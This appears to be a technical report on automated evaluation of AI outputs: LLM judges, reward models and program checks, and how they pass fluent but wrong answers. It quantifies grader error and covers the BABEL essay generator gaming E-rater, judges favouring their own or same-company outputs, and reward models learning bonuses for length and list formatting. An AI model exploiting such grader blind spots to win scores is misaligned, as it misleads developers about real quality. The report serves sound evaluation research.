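# Counting Fluency as Success in Automated Evaluation

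## What an automated grader sees and what it scores

Automated evaluation uses software instead of human readers to score what AI systems produce. Developers use it because human checking is slow. For *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) spent an estimated 200 person-hours labelling the comments that five language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. The scores help decide which models rank highest and, when developers train on them, what the next model learns to write. A grader is any model, program or voting public that turns an output into a score or a preference. Graders fail in many ways. One is to count fluency as success, which is hard to notice from the scores alone. A grader that has nothing to check an answer against tends to pass text that is well formed, detailed and confident, whether or not it is true.

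### From the task to the published figure

A user asked what it costs, on average, to add a second floor to a house. A retrieval-augmented system, which fetches relevant passages and then writes an answer from them, fetched three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. But the first passage gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly as much as $400 to $500. The case comes from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of nearly 18,000 machine-written responses. Hired annotators marked whatever the sources contradicted or did not support, and they marked this answer as contradicting its source.

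Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked a language model whether the same answer contained an error. Given only the answer, the model reported no error in three separate runs. When they added the three passages, the model flagged the answer and quoted the price range.

The same reply would have been right if the passages had not mentioned cost, so a judge that sees only the reply cannot tell from the wording whether it is right. General knowledge can sometimes help, since building prices are publicly available, but a judge cannot use it to determine what three particular passages contained.

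In this case, the task is the question together with the passages, and the output is the reply. The grader reads some or all of this and returns a score, here a pass or fail. Somebody then averages the scores over hundreds or thousands of outputs and publishes a percentage or a rank. The meaning of that percentage depends greatly on whether the grader saw the passages, but readers can't tell this from the percentage itself. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing evaluation pipelines either treat the grader's outputs as ground truth, meaning the facts a grade should reflect, or correct for its mistakes only roughly, for example by combining several prompts.

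Four kinds of grader do most automated evaluation. One is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists its inputs as the item, the criteria, the mode of grading and, optionally, a reference such as a verified answer. The judge returns a verdict, often with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The mode may be pointwise (one answer at a time), pairwise (the better of two) or listwise (a whole set in order). Results from one mode can't be reliably converted into another, since an answer that scores 5 by itself can lose a direct comparison with one that scores 4.

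The second-floor case went wrong because the grader had no reference answer or anything in its place. Grading from the question and the output alone is called reference-free grading. According to Kumar and colleagues, general-purpose judges currently receive the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of criteria to mark item by item. Checks that developers build for retrieval and summarisation also include the source text. Standard templates have no slot for the system prompt, the policy the system had to follow or the tools it called.

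A reward model is trained on preference data to give each answer a score. Developers use these scores in training and to choose among candidate answers. In a preference vote, people pick which of two answers they like better, and a website turns the picks into a ranking. A program check is code that compares the output with a fixed standard. Kumar and colleagues used two program checks. One was the checker that comes with IFEval, a set of instructions whose constraints a program can verify, and the other was the answer key of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

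A reward model or a voter can't grade the second-floor answer any better than the judge could, unless somebody attaches the passages. A program that searched the reply for a dollar amount would correctly reject it, but would also accept an invented price. Good prose doesn't affect the program's result, but the program tests only what its author wrote it to test.

### Fluency and adequacy

Machine translation researchers have distinguished adequacy from fluency for decades. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes tests sponsored by the US defence research agency ARPA in the early 1990s. The evaluators read only English. To rate adequacy, they went through a professional translation fragment by fragment and judged how much of its information the machine's version contained. To rate fluency, they judged sentence by sentence whether the machine's version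 read like good English, without seeing the professional translation and so "without knowing the accuracy of the content". A rater can judge fluency from the output alone but needs a second document to judge adequacy. A judge that receives only the second-floor answer lacks that document, as the fluency raters did, although it is prompted to judge adequacy.

From here on, "fluency" means how well formed, organised and assured a text is, regardless of whether it is true. It includes length, formatting and confident tone, and is somewhat broader than ARPA's use of the word. Other work uses the term loosely. *SummEval*, a benchmark of news summaries, defined fluency for its human raters, but *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examined three papers that ran LLM judges on the benchmark and found that only one used that definition. One of the other two gave no definition.

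People can rate fluency separately from content if told to. *GLEU* (Mutton, Dras and colleagues, 2007) asked twenty volunteers to score sentences for fluency while ignoring their meaning, with "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" as the example of fluent nonsense. The volunteers' scores correlated at 0.70 on average. Automated graders can be given the same instruction. A judge prompt in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) limits the score to fluency and forbids any penalty for false or unsupported claims. It also excludes verbosity, so its scores measure something narrower than fluency as defined above. Problems arise when a prompt requests one overall score without specifying how much each quality should count.

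In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) used expert error annotations from recent translation contests to rank the competing systems twice, by adequacy and by fluency. Depending on the language pair and year, 26% to 33% of system pairs changed order between the two rankings. They also found that the popular automatic metrics lean towards adequacy, so automated evaluation does not necessarily favor fluency. All of those metrics use either the source sentence or a reference translation.

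Human readers without such help do poorly. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people a series of machine translations, each followed by a human translation of the same text. One clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. A smooth translation with the wrong meaning caused no significant drop compared with a control group, even after readers had seen the human version. The study was a pilot with one example of each error, and some readers may not have noticed that the two versions conflicted. Still, it gives little reason to expect that public voting will catch errors in meaning that a judge misses.

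Essay-marking software had this problem long before language models did. Ellis Page, who developed the first such system in the 1960s, accepted that a computer could not measure good diction and proposed counting uncommon words instead. Decades later, E-rater, the engine of the US testing company ETS, still relied on rare words, long words and essay length. In 2014 Les Perelman of MIT and three students wrote BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into grammatical gibberish. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) reports submitting 38 BABEL essays to a practice site for the GRE, the American graduate-school admission test. All scored at least 4 out of 6 and 16 scored 6, including one with the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Researchers at ETS did not dispute the effect. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated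 Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that most of 106,239 BABEL essays scored 4 or 5 on the 2014 engine. E-rater adds up weighted features such as correct spelling, transition phrases and varied vocabulary, and BABEL essays have plenty of each. The paper also describes a detector that separated BABEL essays from genuine ones without error, but it uses those same features, so it detects BABEL's odd vocabulary more than its lack of meaning. Perelman replied that candidates could not run BABEL in an exam room but could memorise long words.

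### Counting the errors

Measuring how badly a grader errs requires a definition of "correct" and a set of outputs whose correctness has been established independently. In RAGTruth, "correct" means faithful to the passages, so Niu and colleagues counted a statement as a hallucination if the passages did not support it, even when it might be true. The two annotators who labelled each response agreed 91.8% of the time, so the labels themselves contain some errors.

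Take 100 answers, 90 of them correct, and a grader that passes or fails each one. The counts are invented.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Answer wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The second-floor answer is one of the 7 when the judge doesn't have the passages and one of the 3 when it does. The published accuracy would be 95%, while the true accuracy is 90%.

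Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, 88/90 or 0.98. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes, 7/10 or 0.70. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails, 3/10 or 0.30. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, (0.98 + 0.30)/2 = 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Overall agreement, or accuracy, is the share of all verdicts that are correct, (88 + 3)/100 = 0.91.

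Cohen's kappa measures how far that agreement exceeds chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It is κ = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates Pe by multiplying, for each label, the shares of answers given that label in the two sets, then adding the products. Here 90% of the answers are correct and the grader passes 95%, so Pe = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86, and κ = (0.91 − 0.86)/(1 − 0.86) = 0.36.

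So this grader grades 91% of answers correctly but passes seven in ten of the wrong ones. This is possible because overall agreement is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of correct and wrong answers. Only one tenth of the answers here are wrong, so specificity gets a weight of one tenth. A grader that passed every answer without reading it would have an overall agreement of 90%, one percentage point lower, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a kappa of 0. If the original grader's two error rates stay the same and only the mix of answers changes, the measures change as follows.

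| Correct answers in 100 | Overall agreement | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Jain and colleagues found that most automated judges of student-program comments passed more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with exactly those two rates would match the human labels about 91% of the time, while one that passed every comment would match them about 92.5% of the time.

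Kappa exposes a grader that passes everything, which overall agreement does not, but the last column shows why kappa is hard to compare across datasets. When one label dominates, chance agreement rises towards observed agreement and kappa falls, even if the grader's verdicts on hard cases are sound. *AdversaBench* (2026) traces this paradox to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. Kappa is better suited to tasks with no ground truth, where the question is whether two graders have the same preferences, but it is lower than raw agreement there too. On MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two answers or calls a tie, the judge with the highest kappa of the 21 in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

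Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that, where the truth is known, correcting for chance is irrelevant and judges should be chosen by balanced accuracy. Their reason is that when a judge compares two models and has the same error rates for both, the gap it measures is the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. In the invented table, J is 0.28, so a real difference of ten points would show up as less than three. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it ranks judges identically.

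The choice of measure can reverse a decision. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the rest; the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). In that example, "positive" means a violation. Many papers on error detection also call it a false positive when a judge flags something harmless, which is the reverse of the usage earlier in this report, so it is worth checking the convention before copying a rate from one paper into another. Balanced accuracy is the same under either convention.

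Kumar and colleagues used that measure to quantify the effect of withholding the source passages. They gave three judges 1,100 claims that people had already checked against source documents. Balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents, not far above chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Judges without the source are not always too lenient, however, so a low pass rate does not prove that a grader has checked anything. On a set of news summaries, a judge without the article flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct ones.

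## Check whether a judge can grade without an answer key

A judge with no reference can still compare an answer with information it learned in training. This works only if that information is correct, which a developer can check before relying on the judge's scores.

### Have the judge answer the questions itself

The check needs a sample of questions with verified answers. The developer has the judge answer each question in a separate call and marks its answers against the key. The judge then grades other models' answers to the same questions without seeing the key. The developer measures how well these grades agree with the true labels, separately for the questions the judge answered correctly and those it got wrong, and then repeats the grading with the key in the prompt. A judge that grades well only on questions it answered correctly is in effect comparing every output with its own answer.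 If its grading improves with the key, the errors came from missing knowledge, since a badly worded prompt would have kept causing them.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, ran this check on 1,200 answers. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions in 80 two-part conversations, each question with a worked reference answer, and spent about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and corrected 15 of their reference answers, which were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each answer against the human reference and counted it as wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

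Five of the six models also served as judges. In the pairwise task, a judge saw one correct and one wrong answer to the same question, in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order. The judge had either no reference, an answer it had written itself, or the human reference. The table gives Cohen's kappa for agreement between each judge and the experts.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Self-written reference | Human reference |
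|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
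| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

On the questions GPT-4o could not answer, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference answer, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference, and 0.83 with the human reference. The margins of error on the two lower figures overlap, so it is uncertain from GPT-4o's results alone whether its own wrong answer made its grading worse, but none of the other four judges gained from a wrong answer of its own either. The rise to 0.83 is much larger than the margins of error, and is evidence that the answers to those questions were not simply too long or muddled to grade.

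A pipeline that passes or fails one answer at a time is closer to the study's other task, in which the judge marked single answers. Without a reference, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it could not. With the human reference, kappa was 0.59 and 0.81, respectively. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so comparing reference types on the same questions is safer than comparing the two groups of questions. Still, a kappa of 0.46 is modest, and a judge that knows the answer can still mark badly. Testing whether a judge can answer the questions itself can therefore identify an unsuitable judge more easily than it can confirm a reliable one.

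The size of this problem depends on how many questions the judge can't answer. GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly, so nearly a third of the questions fell in the group it graded badly. For Llama 3.3, more than half did.

A model can write the reference if people verify it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.69 when given human references, 0.61 when given verified GPT-4o answers, and 0.46 when given no reference. With references that Krumdick and colleagues had edited to be subtly wrong, kappa fell to 0.21, so a faulty key can be worse than none. Judges also don't always follow the key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that scores become unreliable when the reference contradicts the answer the judge would otherwise give.

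The judges in *No Free Labels* also passed wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, especially when they had no reference answer or had written the reference themselves. A developer who uses the same model to write and grade answers can therefore expect a higher false-positive rate than a test on other models' answers would show.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, ran a similar check in three languages. They measured what each judge knew about the task, then added a reference answer to the prompt and varied its position. Without the reference, the judges tended to credit wrong answers. Adding it flipped up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings. These flips were not necessarily corrections, but on a subset that people had also marked, the changes mostly brought the judges into line with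 the human verdicts. They recommend calibrating a judge on a sample graded with references before using it without them.

### Stronger judges

All five judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024. Newer models can answer many more questions, so there should be fewer questions on which they grade badly.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) is the usual test of whether a judge can grade without an answer key. It turns difficult datasets in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding into pairs of answers, one objectively correct and one not, and the judge has to pick the correct one. The main set has 350 pairs, and each judge sees every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for a position. In 2024, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. Reward models scored 59% to 64%, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

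The best judges now get more than nine in ten right. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) reported 94.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both with extended reasoning. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured 93.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.9% for GPT-5.4. Cheaper judges are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 71.7%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model, scored 94.0% on RewardBench, a general test of preferences, but only 71.1% on JudgeBench.

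Much of the gain seems to come from the judge solving the problem before it gives a verdict. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4%. A small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, went from 65.6% to 84.0% when Subramanian let it reason first. The study also tested 14 decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and cannot write out any reasoning. On their own, they scored between 66.6% and 84.6%. GPT-5.6 then wrote a short answer to each question, which nobody verified. With these answers as references, eleven of the 14 models scored 90.3% or more. Their verdicts now relied on GPT-5.6's ability to solve the problems, so they would presumably inherit its mistakes.

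Giving the judge a generated reference did not help everywhere. On RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of four answers, it lowered the strongest decision model's score from 87.0% to 81.8%. The judge was asked only whether an answer's conclusion matched the reference. That check suits problems with one right answer, but it probably misses other reasons one answer is better than another.

A high JudgeBench score is weaker evidence than it looks for a pipeline that grades single answers. Each pair contains a correct answer, so the judge only has to pick the better one and never has to reject both. Krumdick and colleagues also found higher agreement on pairs than on single answers. JudgeBench's problems are the kind a strong model can often solve itself, and some of the underlying datasets may have been in its training data.

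Li and colleagues found that judges did much worse on ordinary prose. They gave three judges 200 general responses, half of which people had labelled as containing hallucinations, with no source or reference to check them against. GPT-5.4, which had scored 90.9% on JudgeBench, agreed with 56.0% of the labels, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with 54.0%, and Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, with 53.5%. Yet the judges' average stated confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96, so a rule that sent only uncertain verdicts to a person would have caught few of the errors.

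The labels may be part of the problem. Li and colleagues rechecked a sample of short answers from the same dataset, HaluEval. For 24 of the 26 answers that both Jev and GPT-6 had apparently got wrong, the evidence did not support the dataset's label. The labels on the 200 prose responses could contain similar mistakes, which would make the judges look worse than they are. The study also did not run GPT-6 on those responses. Still, a developer can't assume that a judge that does well on exam-style problems can also spot an invented detail in a paragraph.

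*AgentJudgeBench*, a set of 3,808 workflows in which AI agents call software tools, shows a similar limit. Without ground truth, judges of every size levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy on the hard cases. Giving them the ground truth sometimes lowered their agreement with the labels, but a structured rubric raised it by up to 6.5 points.

### Facts the judge cannot know

A better model will not help when an answer depends on a document the judge has not seen. In the study described in the previous section, Kumar and colleagues gave three judges claims from the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, with and without the source documents. The best balanced accuracy without the documents was 0.587 and the worst with them was 0.775, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

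The wrong kind of answer key doesn't close this gap. When the researchers had the judge grade news summaries using a correct reference summary instead of the article, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it achieved with neither. An article can have many correct summaries, so a detail that is missing from the reference may still be true.

Kumar and his co-authors work at Hosho, a company, and derived many of their predictions from a theory of control systems. Before the experiments, they recorded 83 testable claims in a private repository, most with a numerical threshold. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. That is a poor record for the theory, but it matters less for the LLM-AggreFact comparison, because that comparison uses the benchmark's own human labels and changes only whether the judge sees the document.

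The self-answering check works here too. The developer asks the judge the question without giving it the document that contains the answer. If the judge can't answer, it has no basis for grading other answers.

### Is checking easier than solving?

One objection to tying a judge's grading to its own ability is that checking is often easier than solving, so a judge might recognise a correct solution it could not have written. For example, finding the prime factors of a 300-digit number is hard, but any computer can multiply two proposed factors and compare the result.

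*No Free Labels* found that, even without a reference, four of the five judges agreed with the experts more than chance would predict on questions the judges could not answer. Llama 3.3 had a kappa of 0.39 on these questions, but this was half its kappa on the questions it could answer.

The objection holds fully where a program can check every step. In Lean, a language for formal proofs, the author writes each inference in a form that a small program called the kernel can verify. The kernel needs no mathematical insight, and, as with other program checks, the quality of the writing doesn't affect its result. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted proved. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) points out that formal checking can also be too strict, since a minor slip is enough to fail a mostly correct argument.

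A proof in ordinary prose leaves steps out. The judge has to decide whether each gap is harmless, which often requires doing the mathematics. Petrov and colleagues asked eleven models to prove the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models often called a crucial step trivial without justifying it. Two experts with olympiad experience marked each problem, and the six problems were worth 42 marks in total. The researchers then tried three language models as graders, giving them the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of marking. The table shows the average marks for four of the eleven models.

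| Author of the proofs | Experts | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many marks as the experts did. It gave its highest marks to QwQ's proofs, which were nearly worthless. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ's simpler write-ups were easier for the grader to follow. o4-mini's marks were much closer to the experts', but it gave 41.3% more points to proofs by models from OpenAI, which also makes o4-mini.

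Unlike the judges in *No Free Labels*, these judges failed even with a key, probably because a proof can't be compared with a key as a final figure can. A correct proof may take another route, and a wrong one may follow the reference closely except at the step that fails. The judge therefore has to understand the argument, and o3-mini and Claude 3.7 had shown little sign that they could. Their own proofs earned 0.9 and 1.5 marks out of 42.

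Proof grading has since improved, though how much depends on what the judge has to decide. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, October 2025) found that models could reliably flag incorrect proofs, including subtly incorrect ones, but were poor at awarding partial credit.

A year later, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the task harder in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They took correct proofs of the same six olympiad problems and inserted errors worth a chosen number of marks, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. They used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement. This is a form of Cohen's kappa for ordered grades that penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the grades, so a judge that is four marks off is penalized sixteen times as much as one that is one mark off.

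With only the problem and the proof, the best of 14 models reached 0.53. With a reference solution and a marking scheme as well, the models stayed below 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues examined four models in more detail. Even with the solution and the scheme, three were too generous by an average of 1.4 to 2.2 marks out of 7, and the fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was slightly too harsh. The sample was small, at six problems, and inserted errors may be harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

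Judges do better when they only have to pass or fail a proof and have a correct one to compare it with. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used a benchmark of olympiad proofs graded by experts and counted 6 or 7 marks out of 7 as a pass. On 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts 85.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs about a hundredth as much, agreed 87.5% of the time, but the difference is too small to rank them. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time.

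Grayzel contrasts this with a 2026 study by Naik and colleagues, in which judges had no reference proof and the cheap ones trailed the strongest models by about ten percent in accuracy. This suggests that a reference solution spares the judge work it would otherwise have to do. The two studies differ in other ways, but the pattern matches JudgeBench, where supplying an answer raised most of the weak judges nearly to the level of the strong ones. Together, the results suggest that checking prose without an answer key requires much of the ability needed to solve the problem.

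### Panels of judges

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several and take a vote. Whether this helps depends on how often each judge is wrong and whether they are wrong on the same answers.

Suppose three judges each pass 70% of wrong answers and 98% of correct ones, like the invented grader in the previous section, and suppose their errors are independent. A majority vote passes a wrong answer if at least two judges do:

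0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The vote is worse than a single judge. When the judges' errors are independent, majority voting lowers the false-positive rate only if each judge passes fewer than half of the wrong answers. If all three judges must pass an answer, the rate falls to 0.7³ = 0.343, and sensitivity falls from 0.98 to 0.98³ = 0.94. But if the three judges always make the same mistakes, either rule leaves the false-positive rate at 0.70 and triples the number of judge calls.

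Real judges share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a decision model, with three inexpensive language models from different companies on 5,003 judgements, each of one criterion applied to one text. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, the language models repeated its wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, the corresponding figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

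Some of these shared errors may not be real errors. On criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that this could happen if the human raters followed unwritten conventions. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 was right on only 9.6% of the 311 items that at least ten of 13 other judges got wrong, but many of those items had questionable labels. Either way, a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests.

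The proof-grading results let us compare voting rules directly. Grayzel combined three cheap judges, all of which had the reference proof, on the full set of 1,000 proofs. The false-positive rates below follow from the study's reported precision and recall.

| Rule | Agreement with experts | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 0.873 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
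| Majority of three | 0.863 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| All three must pass | 0.879 | 0.78 | 0.07 |

The majority vote did not beat the best single judge, although Grayzel had expected it to be the safest choice. The differences in overall agreement between these three rules are small enough to be noise. The choice between them depends on which kind of error is worse, and requiring unanimity suits a pipeline in which false positives do the most harm. Even then, experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three judges passed.

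A panel can also help when its members miss different defects. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found 62.5% of the real defects in a set of difficult reasoning traces, and most of its complaints were correct. Combining it with other models mainly recovered defects that a single judge had missed. But GPT-5.4 scored about ten points higher than the next best model on the study's combined measure, so a developer might do better to change the judge first.

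Other evidence for panels measures consistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge kept its preference when two answers swapped places and whether its preferences over six answers formed a coherent order. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep a stable preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, and panels improved on single judges by up to 15%. Across 13 models, the more consistent judges also tended to be more accurate, but because the test uses no correct answers, a panel that shares a false belief would pass it easily.

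Disagreement between judges is more informative. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to compare pairs of answers on 87 qualities. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed about harmfulness in 91.5% of comparisons, but about whether the final answer was correct in only 66.0%. When judges disagree about correctness, it is reasonable to fetch a reference answer or send the item to an expert.

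Some pipelines use a second judge only when the first is unsure. In two studies, the main benefit of this was lower cost. Li and colleagues let Jev decide the pairs on which it was confident and passed the other 31% to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. Rao and Callison-Burch tried similar arrangements on their criteria and gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they chose the threshold after seeing the results.

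Before paying for a panel of judges, a developer can use a labelled sample to measure how often two judges share errors. Of the wrong answers that one judge passes, the developer calculates the share that the second also passes. If that share is close to the second judge's overall false-positive rate, the two err roughly independently, and requiring both to pass an answer will remove many false positives. If it is close to 100%, the second judge adds almost nothing, and the money is better spent on reference answers.

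## Test how much a grader rewards presentation

A grader that can identify the right answer can still give a higher score to a wrong one that is better presented. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a judgement bias, separate from a judgement error. The bias comes from something irrelevant to the task, such as length or a confident tone, while an error comes from missing knowledge or poor reasoning, which an answer key can often make up for. To find a bias, a developer changes how an answer is presented without changing its content and checks whether the score moves.

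### Change one feature at a time

The developer takes a set of answers, makes a second version of each that differs in one feature, and has the grader score both. The feature might be length, list formatting, technical vocabulary or expressions of certainty. If the grader compares answers directly, the developer should present each pair in both orders. If presentation had no effect, the grader would declare a tie or choose each version about half the time. With 100 pairs, a 60% rate of choosing one version has a margin of error of about ten points, so detecting small effects takes several hundred pairs.

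A language model can write the second version, but it tends to change other things too. To deal with this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites. Both had passed through the model, so the other changes it makes should largely cancel out.

They also asked people to choose between the two versions, with three raters for each of 100 pairs per feature. This matters because some presentation is useful. Reward models and people both preferred lists to prose, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. On pairs where one version had more jargon or vaguer claims, the reward models disagreed with the majority of raters more than half the time. LLM judges chose the version that flattered the user in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people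 chose it in about 50%. If the score is supposed to measure correctness, a preference for lists is a fault even though people share it.

The next test adds wrong answers. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give an example with a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B. A sentence correctly saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

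A full test has four cells because each question needs a correct and a wrong answer, each in a plain and a polished version. Here are invented pass rates for a grader that passes or fails one answer at a time.

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers passed | 90% | 96% |
| Wrong answers passed | 30% | 55% |

Each row shows the effect of presentation with the content fixed. Polish raises the pass rate by 6 points for correct answers and 25 points for wrong ones. Each column gives the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate for one style. Balanced accuracy is 0.80 on plain answers and about 0.71 on polished ones, so this grader is worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones when they are polished.

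The grader can still rank a less accurate system higher, even though it passes plain correct answers far more often than polished wrong ones. Suppose system A answers 60% of questions correctly and writes plainly, while system B answers 50% correctly and writes well. System A's pass rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%. System B's is 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 55% = 75.5%, which is 9.5 points higher.

### How surface features enter a reward model's score

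A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which someone has marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Training adjusts the model to make this loss small, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the score the model gives an answer. The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability, so equal scores mean a 50% chance that the first answer is chosen, and a two-point lead means 88%. The loss falls as the chosen answer's lead grows, regardless of why someone chose it.

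Suppose a reward model's only input is which of two answers is longer, and it gives the longer one a bonus b. If people chose the longer answer in a share p of the pairs, the average loss is −p log σ(b) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(b)). This is smallest when σ(b) = p, which means b = log(p/(1 − p)). The bonus is therefore zero when p = 1/2 and positive when p is higher.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which people chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.24 to 0.53 in the imaginary model. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 training pairs from Skywork, a widely used collection. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time, which would give a bonus of 0.64.

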